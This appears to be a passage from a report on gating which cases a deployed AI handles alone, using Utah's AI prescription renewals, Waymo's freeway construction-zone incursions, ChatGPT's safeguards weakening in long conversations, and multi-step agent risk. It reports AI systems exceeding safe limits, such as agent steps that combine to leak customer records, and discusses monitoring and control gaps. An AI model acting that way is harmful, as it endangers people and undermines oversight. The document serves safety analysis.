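Some complications were more common in the low-risk group: delivery with forceps or a vacuum device, the baby's first stool in the amniotic fluid, and infection of the membranes around the baby. This may be partly because women with known risk factors more often have a planned caesarean, which makes forceps unnecessary. A gate can therefore sort cases correctly by overall risk even though a particular complication is more common in the low-risk group.

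The 29% would be a high estimate of how often a gate fails, because it counts every complication that needed more than routine care, including many that hospitals treat without lasting harm. Birth certificates also do not show whether a danger arose during labour or was already present, so the figure combines failures of P3 with failures of P1.

Transfusions are a better measure of serious complications. In *Risk stratification during antenatal care failed to identify most mothers*, a study that followed pregnant women in Kenya, 1.2% of low-risk and 2.4% of high-risk women needed one. But 156 of the 334 transfusions (46.7%) went to low-risk women, because that group was nearly twice as large. Women who had expressed concern about complications needed transfusions as often as those who hadn't, 1.6% in both groups.

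Danilack and colleagues want planners to consider the 29% figure when judging whether birth centres and hospitals have the necessary resources. A low-risk label can justify starting care in a simpler place, as long as staff keep watching for complications and can transfer the mother to more specialised care in time.

### Utah's proposed schedules

Doctronic's AI interviews the patient before every renewal, so Utah's pilot already rechecks each case every 30 to 90 days. But the interview collects mostly the same kind of information each time, so it could repeatedly miss changes that cause no symptoms. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed adding physician visits and tests for a few of the riskier drugs.

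| Drug | First safeguard | First physician visit | Later physician visits or reviews | What the physician reassesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | First fill lasts only 30 days | About day 90 | Twice a year | Kidney function and whether the patient still needs the drug |
| Long-term prednisone | None specified | Day 60 | Every three months | Risks to blood sugar, bones and the adrenal glands |
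| Chlorthalidone | Blood panel within 30 days of the first refill | Day 90 | None specified | Salts in the blood and blood pressure |

These schedules are much better than repeated interviews because they bring in information that the first gate lacked. Suppose 2% of low-risk patients stopped being low-risk each month, an invented rate. About 4% of prednisone patients would then have changed by their first visit, and 5.9% before each later one. For the blood thinners, the share would be 5.9% at day 90 and 11.4% before each twice-yearly review. Chlorthalidone patients have no scheduled visit after day 90, so a year later the share would be 21.5%, less any changes the AI's interviews caught.

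Patients on blood thinners would see a physician less often than patients on prednisone, even though blood thinners can cause fatal bleeding, because the AI would also screen them for bleeding before every refill. Patients can notice bleeding, but they can't feel the bone loss that prednisone can cause. It makes sense to ask patients often about changes they can notice and to schedule tests for the ones they can't.

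The office also proposed to ban the AI from renewing short, tapering courses of steroids. Each course would need its own active prescription, so the AI's permission would end with the course. The proposal sets no schedule for levothyroxine or metformin, although silent changes matter for both.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

The driverless taxi company Waymo sends its cars only onto roads and into conditions it has approved. This limit works as an eligibility gate for trips. A freeway trip can pass the gate and become dangerous minutes later, when the car reaches a lane closed for construction.

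Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones in spring 2026, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Six times in April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

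The Phoenix closures were planned, so a feed listing them could have kept the cars away even if the cars misread the signs. The Bay Area incidents may involve a different fault. If a car detected the cones but drove on to avoid something else, the software gave the closure too little weight, and better detection would not have stopped the car.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents and recalled 3,871 vehicles, all of which had new software by 29 June. The update helped cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones more priority, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed how it handles planned closures and made more help from remote staff available. According to the filing, freeway service began to resume on 25 June, although *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates its return to late July.

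On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from all the state's freeways. It called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were present. Waymo then paused its freeway service in other states too.

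Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closures.

Waymo also points to an 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes compared with human drivers. This is compatible with the DMV's concern, because nearly all of the miles behind that figure were probably driven with no construction crew nearby. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the few miles where one was present. The November incidents show that the June update was not a complete fix. Outsiders cannot tell whether the update reduced the rate of failures without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly between June and November.

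Federal investigators are asking a similar question about Waymo's cars and school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, but most of the known violations came after the company said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Fixes for drift need testing in service, just as the original system does.

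### Conversations that become a crisis

A chatbot conversation can begin with homework and turn to suicide hours later. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent. After many more messages, it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented, because parts of its safety training can weaken as the conversation grows.

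A long conversation can become riskier because the user's state gets worse, which raises the harm an error could do, or because the model becomes less reliable, which makes an error more likely. Both can happen together. OpenAI also described a failure in which the classifier that blocks harmful content underestimates how serious the content is, which can happen without either change.

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which takes more time to work out its answer. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the routing works message by message and that any switch away from the default model is temporary.

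Even a check on every message may miss a change in risk if it judges each message alone and every message looks ordinary. Suppose a user writes about feeling hopeless on Monday, then opens a new chat on Thursday to ask for help with a will and with finding a new home for their dog. Each of Thursday's requests is routine by itself, but together with Monday's conversation they could be a warning sign of suicide. Checking single messages more often would not reveal it.

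OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier signs of serious danger for use in later conversations. A specially trained model writes them, and the system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. This kind of remedy suits the problem of unreported information because it gives the gate facts that the gate would otherwise lack.

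In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, the new measures improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests that spanned several conversations, the gains on the default model were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI found no meaningful loss of quality in everyday chats. Graders gave the summaries an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes that could mislead a later conversation.

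The improvements are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If a 50% improvement means that the share of safe responses became one and a half times as large, the original share was at most two-thirds. Yet The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* had reported OpenAI's claim that an earlier update was over 95% reliable in long, challenging conversations. The most likely explanation is that the 2026 tests were harder, since OpenAI designed them around difficult cases. A reliability figure for long conversations therefore means little without a description of the conversations.

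### Low-risk steps that add up

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a gate that judges each step separately can admit a course of action that it would refuse as a whole. The simplest reason is that small risks accumulate. If each of 50 steps has a 0.5% chance of a serious error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 22%.

A gate with a risk limit of 1% per step would admit all 50 steps. Keeping the risk for the whole task below 1% would require a limit of about 0.02% per step.

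Steps can also be dangerous in combination even when none of them is an error. Suppose an office agent gives a contractor access to a folder, copies customer records into that folder for a report, and turns on automatic sharing by email. An employee might approve each of these steps on its own, but together they send customer records to an outsider. A gate can catch this only if it evaluates each step in light of what the earlier steps have made possible.

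Risk can also build up through repeated approvals. One more 30-day prescription renewal without a blood test adds little risk, so the AI could reasonably approve it. But because the gate assesses only one renewal at a time, the AI could approve twelve in a row by the same reasoning, leaving the patient without a test for a year.

The remedy is to limit the whole course of action as well as each step. An agent's operators can keep a running total of estimated risk, cap the number of actions the agent takes before a person reviews the whole sequence, or require approval for any action that completes a dangerous combination. The refill limit in Utah's agreement is one such cap. A simple cap is often the most dependable choice, because running totals depend on accurate estimates for each step and approval rules cover only the dangerous combinations that someone has thought of.

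### What an exit needs

Finding a changed case is useful only if the AI then gives it up safely. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending the AI's actions. Withholding could mean refusing one renewal, downgrading could mean that a clinician must again approve each renewal, and suspending could mean stopping the service. Under their proposal, each permission covers a particular action within a particular task, so a hospital could withdraw one and leave the rest.

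California's order works in much the same way. Waymo lost the freeways but kept the surface streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. It still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which amounts to a downgrade. Liu and Liu concede that their examples do not show that delegated action is safe, and they call for independent evaluation of how practical the scheme is and how it affects care.

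An exit starts with a trigger, an event that ends the AI's authority over a case. The operators should define it in advance, because an AI that has missed a change can't be relied on to decide that it should stop. Some triggers should also come from outside the system. New California rules let emergency officials electronically order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Automotive Fleet reports that any car already inside must leave and no others may enter. This works even if the cars have not recognised the emergency.

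Some changes set off no trigger, so the AI's permission to handle a case also needs an expiry date. When the permission expires, the case leaves the AI's care unless someone renews it, whereas a case that is only due for a recheck stays admitted if staff forget. If 30% of patients skip each quarterly visit, the recheck catches at most 70% of changes. If the same patients skip every time, the share of changed cases keeps growing, as the last column of the recheck table shows. An expiry date would remove those patients from the AI's care after their first missed visit.

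Somebody must then be ready to take the case. A service with 10,000 admitted patients and the 2% monthly rate would find about 590 changed cases at its first quarterly recheck. If the recheck also wrongly flagged 5% of the unchanged cases, that would add about 470, and clinicians would have more than 1,000 extra patients to see. Spreading the rechecks over the quarter would even out the workload but leave the total the same.

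According to OpenAI's description in August 2025, ChatGPT handles threats to others differently from self-harm. If a user seems to be planning to harm others, a small team of people reviews the conversation and may contact the police if the threat is imminent. For self-harm, ChatGPT directs the user to a crisis line, and OpenAI does not alert the police, out of respect for privacy. The routing system can move a sensitive message to another model, but this does not bring in a person either, so the handoff to a person depends on the user in distress calling the crisis line.

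The case must be in a safe state until a person takes over, and doing nothing is not always safe. A car that stops in a fast freeway lane creates a new hazard. A patient whose blood thinner runs out because of a missed visit may have a stroke, and the Utah office's proposal does not specify what happens to that patient's refills. A short emergency supply and a same-day call from a physician would probably be safer than refusing the refill or renewing it as usual.

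The safe state also has to last long enough. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car should have waited for a new signal to go, rather than proceeding when it saw no signal.

The same applies when an AI gets its authority back. Before Waymo's cars return to the freeways, California requires the company to provide evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. After staff saw unwanted behaviour that tests had missed, OpenAI paused access to an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The company wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. ChatGPT's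 routing, as Turley described it in 2025, has a much weaker condition for return, because the system chooses again at the next message.

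## Changes in the mix of cases the gate admits

Premise P4 requires future admitted cases to resemble the ones in the test. Distribution shift can break this premise by changing which inputs arrive, how common bad cases are, or what an input implies about the outcome. Operators can sometimes correct for the first two changes without checking the outcomes of new cases, but correcting for the third requires those outcomes.

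### One gate under three kinds of shift

Suppose a renewal service receives 10,000 requests, and 500 of them are unsafe to renew. The gate gives each request a high, middle or low score and refers those with low scores. The AI renews every request the gate admits, so each unsafe request admitted is an error. In the test, the gate admits 7,000 requests, 50 of them unsafe, so coverage is 70% and selective risk is 0.7%. The table shows the results for the same gate and threshold under each kind of shift. All the numbers are invented.

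| | High score | Middle score | Low score (referred) | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 5,000, of which 10 unsafe | 2,000, of which 40 unsafe | 3,000 | 70% | 0.7% |
| Different inputs arrive | 2,000, of which 4 unsafe | 5,000, of which 100 unsafe | 3,000 | 70% | 1.5% |
| Unsafe requests become more common | 4,747, of which 20 unsafe | 1,937, of which 80 unsafe | 3,316 | 67% | 1.5% |
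| The same inputs imply more danger | 5,000, of which 65 unsafe | 2,000, of which 40 unsafe | 3,000 | 70% | 1.5% |

*Covariate shift* is a change in the mix of inputs. For example, an advertising campaign might bring in patients who take more medicines, making middle scores more common and high scores rarer. Requests with middle scores are still unsafe 2% of the time, but there are now 5,000 of them instead of 2,000.

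*Label shift* is a change in how common bad cases are. For example, a stomach virus might dehydrate many patients, making some blood-pressure drugs dangerous for them and doubling the number of unsafe requests to 1,000. The gate still catches 90% of these requests, but it now misses 100 instead of 50. Coverage falls slightly because unsafe requests usually get low scores.

*Concept shift* is a change in what an input implies. For example, a popular new supplement might interact with the drug, and the interview might not ask about it. Patients would give the same answers and get the same scores as before, but the share of high-scoring requests that are unsafe would rise from 0.2% to 1.3%.

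Selective risk doubles in all three cases, so a certificate for a 1% limit would no longer hold. Coverage, which operators can read from their records every day, hardly changes. Covariate shift changes the distribution of scores, but operators can detect concept shift only by checking outcomes. A shift can also be harmless. If high scores had become more common instead of rarer, selective risk would have fallen.

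### Experiments with shifted data

Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on three sets of shifted inputs. The first was a toy problem with two crescents of points, which they sheared, rotated and moved. The second was a set of photographs with increasingly severe corruption. The third was Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. As the shift grew, accuracy on admitted cases fell further below what a perfect ordering of the cases would have achieved, and abstention no longer separated easy inputs from hard ones.

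Part of this effect would occur even if the gate sorted cases as well as before, because more errors get past it when the model makes more errors overall. The wider gap therefore does not prove that the confidence scores became worse at ranking cases, although patients would face more errors either way.

Language models show the same weakness. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose from a list of options, as software might when routing a customer's message. They certified thresholds to keep the error rate at or below 10%, then tested them on nine shifted sets of questions with three training runs each, making 27 tests. With a gate based on the probability of the top option, the smaller model (Qwen3-0.6B) exceeded the limit in 15 tests and the larger one (Qwen3-4B) in 5. A learned score that also used the number of options and the margin between the top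 two reduced these counts to 5 and 3. The certificates had 90% confidence, so without a shift the true error rate should exceed the limit in at most about 3 of 27 tests on average. The learned score came close to that, but the tests share questions, so the counts are only a rough guide.

On two of the shifted sets, banking requests with 77 options and financial news with 20, 30 to 60% of the smaller model's answers were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident about, so a stricter threshold could hardly have helped. Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option from some lists, so that any answer would be wrong, and their full system still answered about 60% of those questions. A gate can face this problem whenever a new kind of request fits none of the AI's options.

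### What reweighting can repair

Operators can correct for covariate shift by *reweighting* the original test. They give each test case a weight equal to how common such cases are now, divided by how common they were in the test. In the invented example, middle scores have become 2.5 times as common and high scores 0.4 times as common. The 50 errors in the test therefore count as

10 × 0.4 + 40 × 2.5 = 104,

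while the admitted cases still add up to 7,000. This gives the new selective risk of 1.5% without anyone checking a new outcome. The operators could then admit only requests with high scores, which would lower the risk to 0.2% but coverage from 70% to 20%.

If label shift had doubled the share of unsafe requests, the operators would give unsafe test cases a weight of 2 and safe ones slightly less than 1. They could work out these weights from the scores. In the test, 90% of unsafe requests and 27% of safe ones got low scores, so a rise in low scores from 30% to 33% of all requests would fit such a doubling. But an influx of ordinary patients with low scores would produce the same rise. The operators need some other reason to believe one explanation before choosing the weights.

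Priye and colleagues tested reweighting on requests to a virtual assistant, including out-of-scope requests, which match nothing the assistant can do. The target for precision, the share of admitted requests the gate got right, was at least 90%. When the researchers raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact ratios raised precision to 93.5% but cut coverage to 45.5%. With ratios that a model had estimated from the data, coverage was 68.7%, but precision was 86.7%, below the target. Operators rarely know the exact ratios, so the results with estimated ratios are a better guide to what they can expect.

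Reweighting cannot correct for concept shift. If the same inputs arrive in the same proportions, every weight is 1, and reweighting leaves the test result unchanged. In the invented example, the operators would still calculate the old selective risk of 0.7%, however many new requests they included. They can detect the change only by checking the outcomes of some of the new cases.

Recalibrating on new outcome data can help, but it may leave few cases that are safe to automate. Priye and colleagues simulated concept shift by turning some of the model's confident correct answers into errors. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating on newly labelled cases brought precision back to 91.3% but roughly halved coverage, to 51.7%. At 10%, no threshold passed, so the gate referred every case. Referring every case is a burden for the operators, but it is the right result if the model's confident answers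 can no longer be trusted.

Somebody first has to notice that recalibration is due. In the same study, a monitor checked two signals at 40 points in time and obtained labels for 5% of the traffic. After 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% concept shift only 11.3% of the time. One reason is that a monitor that makes many checks needs a stricter threshold at each one to limit false alarms. Label shift can be much easier to detect. Saeed and colleagues counted how often the model chose each option in a window of 50 requests, and this count detected 95 to 99% of the label shifts that monitors of the model's confidence and inputs missed.

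### Guarantees when any inputs may arrive

Abstention has a theoretical advantage under covariate shift. A model that must answer every question can be wrong arbitrarily often when the inputs change. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Perturbations* that a model that may abstain can keep its errors low even if an adversary chooses the inputs.

Suppose renewing a prescription is safe when the patient's potassium level is within some range, but nobody knows the exact limits. In the training data, all levels from 3.6 to 5.0 were safe, and all levels below 3.2 or above 5.6 were unsafe. The AI can decide new cases in those regions without error and refer cases in the two gaps, from 3.2 to 3.6 and from 5.0 to 5.6. It makes no mistakes even if the new patients have a very different mix of levels, but if all their levels fall in the gaps, the gate refers every case.

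The general method, Rejectron, trains an ordinary classifier and then searches for rival rules that fit the training data equally well but disagree with the classifier on many of the new cases. It refers the cases on which they disagree and repeats the search until no rival disagrees on more than a small share of the remaining cases. The method needs a large number of new cases but no labels for them.

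For *n* labelled training cases and *n* unlabelled new ones, Goldwasser and colleagues define

*ε* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/*δ*) / *n*,

where *d*, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the possible rules are, and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. The AI then wrongly decides at most 2*ε* of the new cases, and the gate refers at most *ε* of any further cases like the old ones. A rule that consists of a single range has *d* = 2. With a million cases of each kind and *δ* at 5%, *ε* is about 1.5%, so errors are at most about 3.1% of new cases. This is a worst-case limit, and actual errors may be much lower. But 3.1% is a share of all new cases, including the referred ones. If the gate admitted only a tenth of them, up to 31% of the admitted cases could be wrong.

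The drawback is lower coverage. The share of new cases that the gate refers is at most the share of old cases it refers plus the *total variation distance* between the two mixes, which is the smallest share of the old mix that must be replaced to obtain the new one. In the covariate-shift example above, 30% of requests moved from high scores to middle scores, so the distance between the two mixes of scores is 30%. A gate that referred 1.5% of the old mix might then refer up to 31.5% of the new one. If the old and new cases have nothing in common, the distance is 100%, and the gate may refer everything.

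The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The correct decision for any input must stay the same, which rules out concept shift. That decision must also follow some rule in the class that the method searches, although there are weaker guarantees for rules that fit imperfectly. Finally, the new cases must be available in batches before the gate decides. A prescription service that answers each patient immediately cannot wait for a batch, but it could run the method overnight and send suspicious renewals to a physician the next morning.

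An experiment with handwritten letters shows why a gate needs access to the new cases. The classifiers were trained only on lower-case letters. SelectiveNet, an existing selective classifier, did well on an even mix of lower-case and capital letters. It referred 46% of them, mostly capitals, and had an error rate below 1%. But it failed when the researchers filled half of the new set with near-copies of a few letters that a classifier had misread. Each copy looked normal individually, and only the number of copies was suspicious. A simple version of the new method, which trains a second model to tell old cases from new ones, handled both sets. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such a gate is no substitute for training data from underrepresented groups, because it may refer cases from those groups far more often.

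Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend the idea to tasks that involve a sequence of actions, such as driving. Their system imitates an expert and stops as soon as another policy that fits the expert's recorded behaviour would act differently. Besides the original demonstrations, it needs recordings of the same expert in the new environment, though these need not include the expert's actions. Dashcam footage from a new city might be enough. The guarantee covers only what happens before the system stops, so operators would have to assess separately whether stopping is safe.

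### Certify or refuse

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure that either certifies both a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage under covariate shift or refuses to certify. The procedure assumes a limit on how many times more common any kind of input can become. They prove that if only this limit is known, no valid procedure can certify every gate that meets both requirements, however much data it has. Operators therefore have to know the weights for reweighting, or sort the inputs into a fixed set of groups and estimate one weight for each.

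In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure issued certificates in 583 when it had the exact weights but in only 8 when it estimated them. None of the certificates was wrong. A method that treated its estimates as exact certified a gate in all 1,024 settings, but in 662 of them its guarantee failed significantly more often than allowed. In one setting, the procedure needed about 16,000 cases to certify the gate every time with exact weights, and about a million with estimated weights.

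The researchers also tested a realistic shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories. They required at most 10% errors and at least 60% coverage. The procedure approved no gate in any of the 2,000 runs, half with Llama-3-8B and half with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method that treated its estimates as correct almost always approved a gate for Llama, and Llama got 27.8% of the questions it answered under that gate wrong. A later check against the correct answers suggested that approving no gate was right, because at 10% errors Llama could have answered only about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%.

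A refusal of this kind is useful because it stops operators from automating based on an outdated test. But Liu and colleagues assume that each input implies the same outcome as before, and that the inputs within each group all become more or less common together. When they simulated violations of the second assumption, the procedure issued false certificates without warning.

### Users the service attracts

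Deployment itself causes some shifts in the mix of cases. People choose whether to use an automated service, and those with a reason to avoid a human decision may choose it more often.

Suppose 100,000 patients want a renewal and 2,000 of the renewals are unsafe. Doctors refuse 1,600 of the unsafe ones and approve everything else. If 25% of the refused patients and 5% of the others then try the AI, it receives 5,320 requests, of which 420 (7.9%) are unsafe. That is nearly four times the 2% rate among all patients. These numbers are invented, but the unsafe share rises whenever refused patients are more likely than others to try the AI.

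This change is partly a concept shift. If the AI cannot see that a doctor refused the renewal, a refused patient may look like any other, and an ordinary-looking request now carries more risk than it did in the test. A record of earlier refusals would help more than a stricter threshold, because the gate could use it to identify which of these patients to refer. Admitted patients can also be lower-risk at first, because people who are comfortable with health apps may be younger and healthier than average. The service may then look safer in its first months than it will be once older patients join.

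Users can also learn which answers lead to approval, and those answers then become weaker evidence that a case is safe.

### When operators can loosen or widen the gate

Operators may also change the mix deliberately. Doctronic, for example, could loosen its gate because reviewers called 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious. Those reviews show which referred cases the AI could have handled, but a looser threshold helps only if the score separates the needless referrals from the rest.

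The operators therefore need results for the cases that the new threshold would admit. Suppose it would admit the 50 highest-scoring referrals out of 280. If reviewers had called 49 of those 50 needless, the case for loosening the threshold would be strong. If they had called only 31% needless, the same share as among all referrals, they would have wanted a physician to see about 34 of the 50.

Operators should report these cases separately, because the overall figure can hide them. In the invented renewal service, if the gate admitted another 250 requests and 20 of them were unsafe, selective risk would rise only from 0.7% to 1.0%, although 8% of the newly admitted requests would be unsafe.

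Operators can switch to a looser threshold without voiding the certificate or running a new test if that threshold has already passed in the fixed testing order that Priye and colleagues use and the population is still the same. If they choose a threshold after seeing which referrals looked unnecessary, they need fresh cases to certify it.

Repeated loosening is also dangerous because operators may never hear about gate misses. They do hear about needless referrals, because these annoy patients and take up physicians' time. If operators adjust the threshold only in response to complaints, they will tend to keep loosening it. They could guard against this by requiring new evidence about admitted cases before each loosening.

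Updating the model needs similar care. Saeed and colleagues accept an update only if it does significantly better on new cases held back from training and loses no more than 5 percentage points of accuracy on older kinds of case. They then certify a new threshold for each kind. Under this procedure, the larger model was 0.4 to 1.4 points less accurate than with simpler ways of updating, which seems a small loss where errors are serious. But the 5-point loss allowed on older kinds of case would be far too large for most medical uses.

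Extending the gate to a new kind of case is a bigger step than loosening a threshold. Experience with one cholesterol drug may be a fair guide to a closely related drug if the same conditions make both dangerous, but it is a poor guide to a drug with different dangers, even if the interview and software stay the same. Utah's rule of 250 reviewed prescriptions per medication group only partly solves this problem. If the state added a drug to a group that had already passed, the AI could renew that drug without a physician's approval, even though its record included no renewals of it. Physicians could instead approve the first few hundred renewals of each added drug, while the established drugs in the group continued as before.

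## Why failures are hard to see among admitted cases

P5 requires someone to notice failures among admitted cases in time to act. Those failures can be hard to find, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a renewal service receives 10,000 requests, and 200 of them are high-risk. The gate catches 90% of the high-risk requests and admits 75% of the others.

| | All requests | Referred | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
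| High-risk | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Low-risk | 9,800 | 2,450 | 7,350 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,630 | 7,370 |

This is a good gate, since high-risk requests make up 2% of all requests but only 0.27% of admitted ones, or about one in 370. Somebody still has to find the 20 high-risk requests it admitted.

### Dangerous cases without warning signs

The 20 high-risk requests that the gate missed differ systematically from the 180 it stopped. It stopped the 180 because they had warning signs it could detect, such as a patient's report of unusual bleeding. In the 20 it missed, nothing in the interview revealed the danger, as when a patient's kidneys are failing without symptoms.

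How many patients are harmed depends on how the AI handles those 20 cases. If it has information the gate lacks, it might err on 10% of them and harm 2 patients. If it relies on the same interview, it shares the gate's blind spots and might err on 60%, harming 12. This overlap is likely when one model does both jobs, and even separate language models often make the same mistakes.

The AI's accuracy on admitted cases would be almost the same whether it harmed 2 patients or 12. Suppose it also makes minor errors on 1% of the low-risk cases it handles, or about 74. Its accuracy would then be 99.0% with 2 patients harmed and 98.8% with 12.

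Testing the AI on known dangerous cases can also mislead operators. They could run it, without letting it act, on the 180 high-risk requests that the gate caught and find that it errs on 18, or 10%. But those requests contain warning signs that the AI can detect too. It could still err on 12 of the 20 high-risk requests that the gate missed, or 60%, and its error rate across all 200 would be only 15%.

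A stricter threshold also doesn't help much if the gate can't separate the 20 from the harmless requests. Halving the number of admitted cases would then catch about 10 of them, with roughly 370 extra referrals for each one caught.

### Outcomes that nobody records

Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the selective labels problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. Researchers can see whether a defendant fails to return to court only if a judge released that defendant, so they can't simply check a model's predictions about people whom judges kept in jail.

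In eligibility gating, operators usually know least about the cases that the AI decides alone, because physicians examine only the referred cases. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process the system is meant to improve.

Medical researchers call a closely related problem *verification bias*. Doctors usually give a definitive test only to patients whose first test looked abnormal, so they seldom find out whom the first test missed. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of 500 patients scanned for cancer.

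| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Cancers expected if all had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy. If patients without a biopsy had cancer at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result, the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

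This correction depends on very few cases. The corrected figure would be 87% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the definitive test. After correction, the study measured the scan's overall accuracy about as precisely as a study of 100 people who all had that test. A good gate creates the same difficulty because it leaves few failures to count among the admitted cases.

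In the renewal example, physicians would find 180 high-risk requests among the referred cases, but nobody would find the 20 that the gate admitted. Someone who looked only at the examined cases would think the gate caught every high-risk request.

Thoroughly examining cases that a test has cleared can reveal problems the test missed. Doctors once treated a level of up to 4.0 in the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as normal. When researchers took biopsies from 2,950 men who had never exceeded that level, they found cancer in 15%. Zepf, in *Tips from Other Journals*, relays the caution that such a rate is expected from autopsy studies, and that cancers at low PSA levels are less likely to matter clinically. Auditors of an AI system need the same caution, because some of the problems they find would never have hurt anyone.

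Selective labels can also corrupt the AI's training. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied three models that look for blocked heart arteries in electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The models were trained on patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test, with later surgery or a stent as the sign of disease. A model's score is the chance that it ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting major heart problems within 30 days, which is worse than guessing.

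Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking ECG has the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as severe symptoms or a blood result. Many of the tested patients with normal-looking ECGs are therefore ill, so a model can learn to treat a normal-looking ECG as a warning. This pattern doesn't hold for the untested patients, most of whom had no other worrying signs.

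The two sets of scores measure different outcomes, because nobody knows which untested patients had blocked arteries. But if an outcome were only harder to predict, the scores would move towards 0.5, not below it. The results for particular diagnoses also support the explanation. Models trained on kinds of heart attack that show up on an ECG scored 0.680 to 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

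A gated service could make the same mistake if it trained the AI on physicians' verdicts about referred cases. Each update might improve the AI on those cases and make it worse on the admitted ones. More data of the same kind might not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a model that learns only from the cases it accepts can end up arbitrarily far from the correct solution. In its example, every accepted case has the same outcome, so the data contain no information about the cases the model rejects.

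### Harm that is rare or late

Even if operators learned of every harm, a clean record would prove little at first. With no harms recorded, the binomial test behind a certificate reduces to the *rule of three*. After *n* independent cases without harm, the true harm rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, since a rate that high would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no harm. That limit is about 1.2% after 250 cases, the number of patients in Utah's first review phase, and about 0.3% after 1,000.

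Both limits are far above the rates in the renewal example, where harm to 2 of the 7,370 admitted patients is 0.03% and harm to 12 is 0.16%. The table shows how often a series of admitted cases would contain no harm.

| Admitted cases observed | No harm, if the AI harms 2 in 7,370 | No harm, if the AI harms 12 in 7,370 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 93% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 20% |

After 250 cases, the more dangerous AI would still have no recorded failures two-thirds of the time. Even 1,000 cases would often not be enough to show that it is more dangerous.

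When harm takes time to appear, a service's safety record looks better than it is, especially if the service is growing. Suppose that admissions double every six months and harm takes a year to appear. The harms that appear this month are among patients admitted a year ago, when there were a quarter as many admissions, so dividing those harms by this month's admissions gives a quarter of the true rate. Operators should instead follow each month's patients as a separate group, much as screening programmes count the cancers that appear between two screenings.

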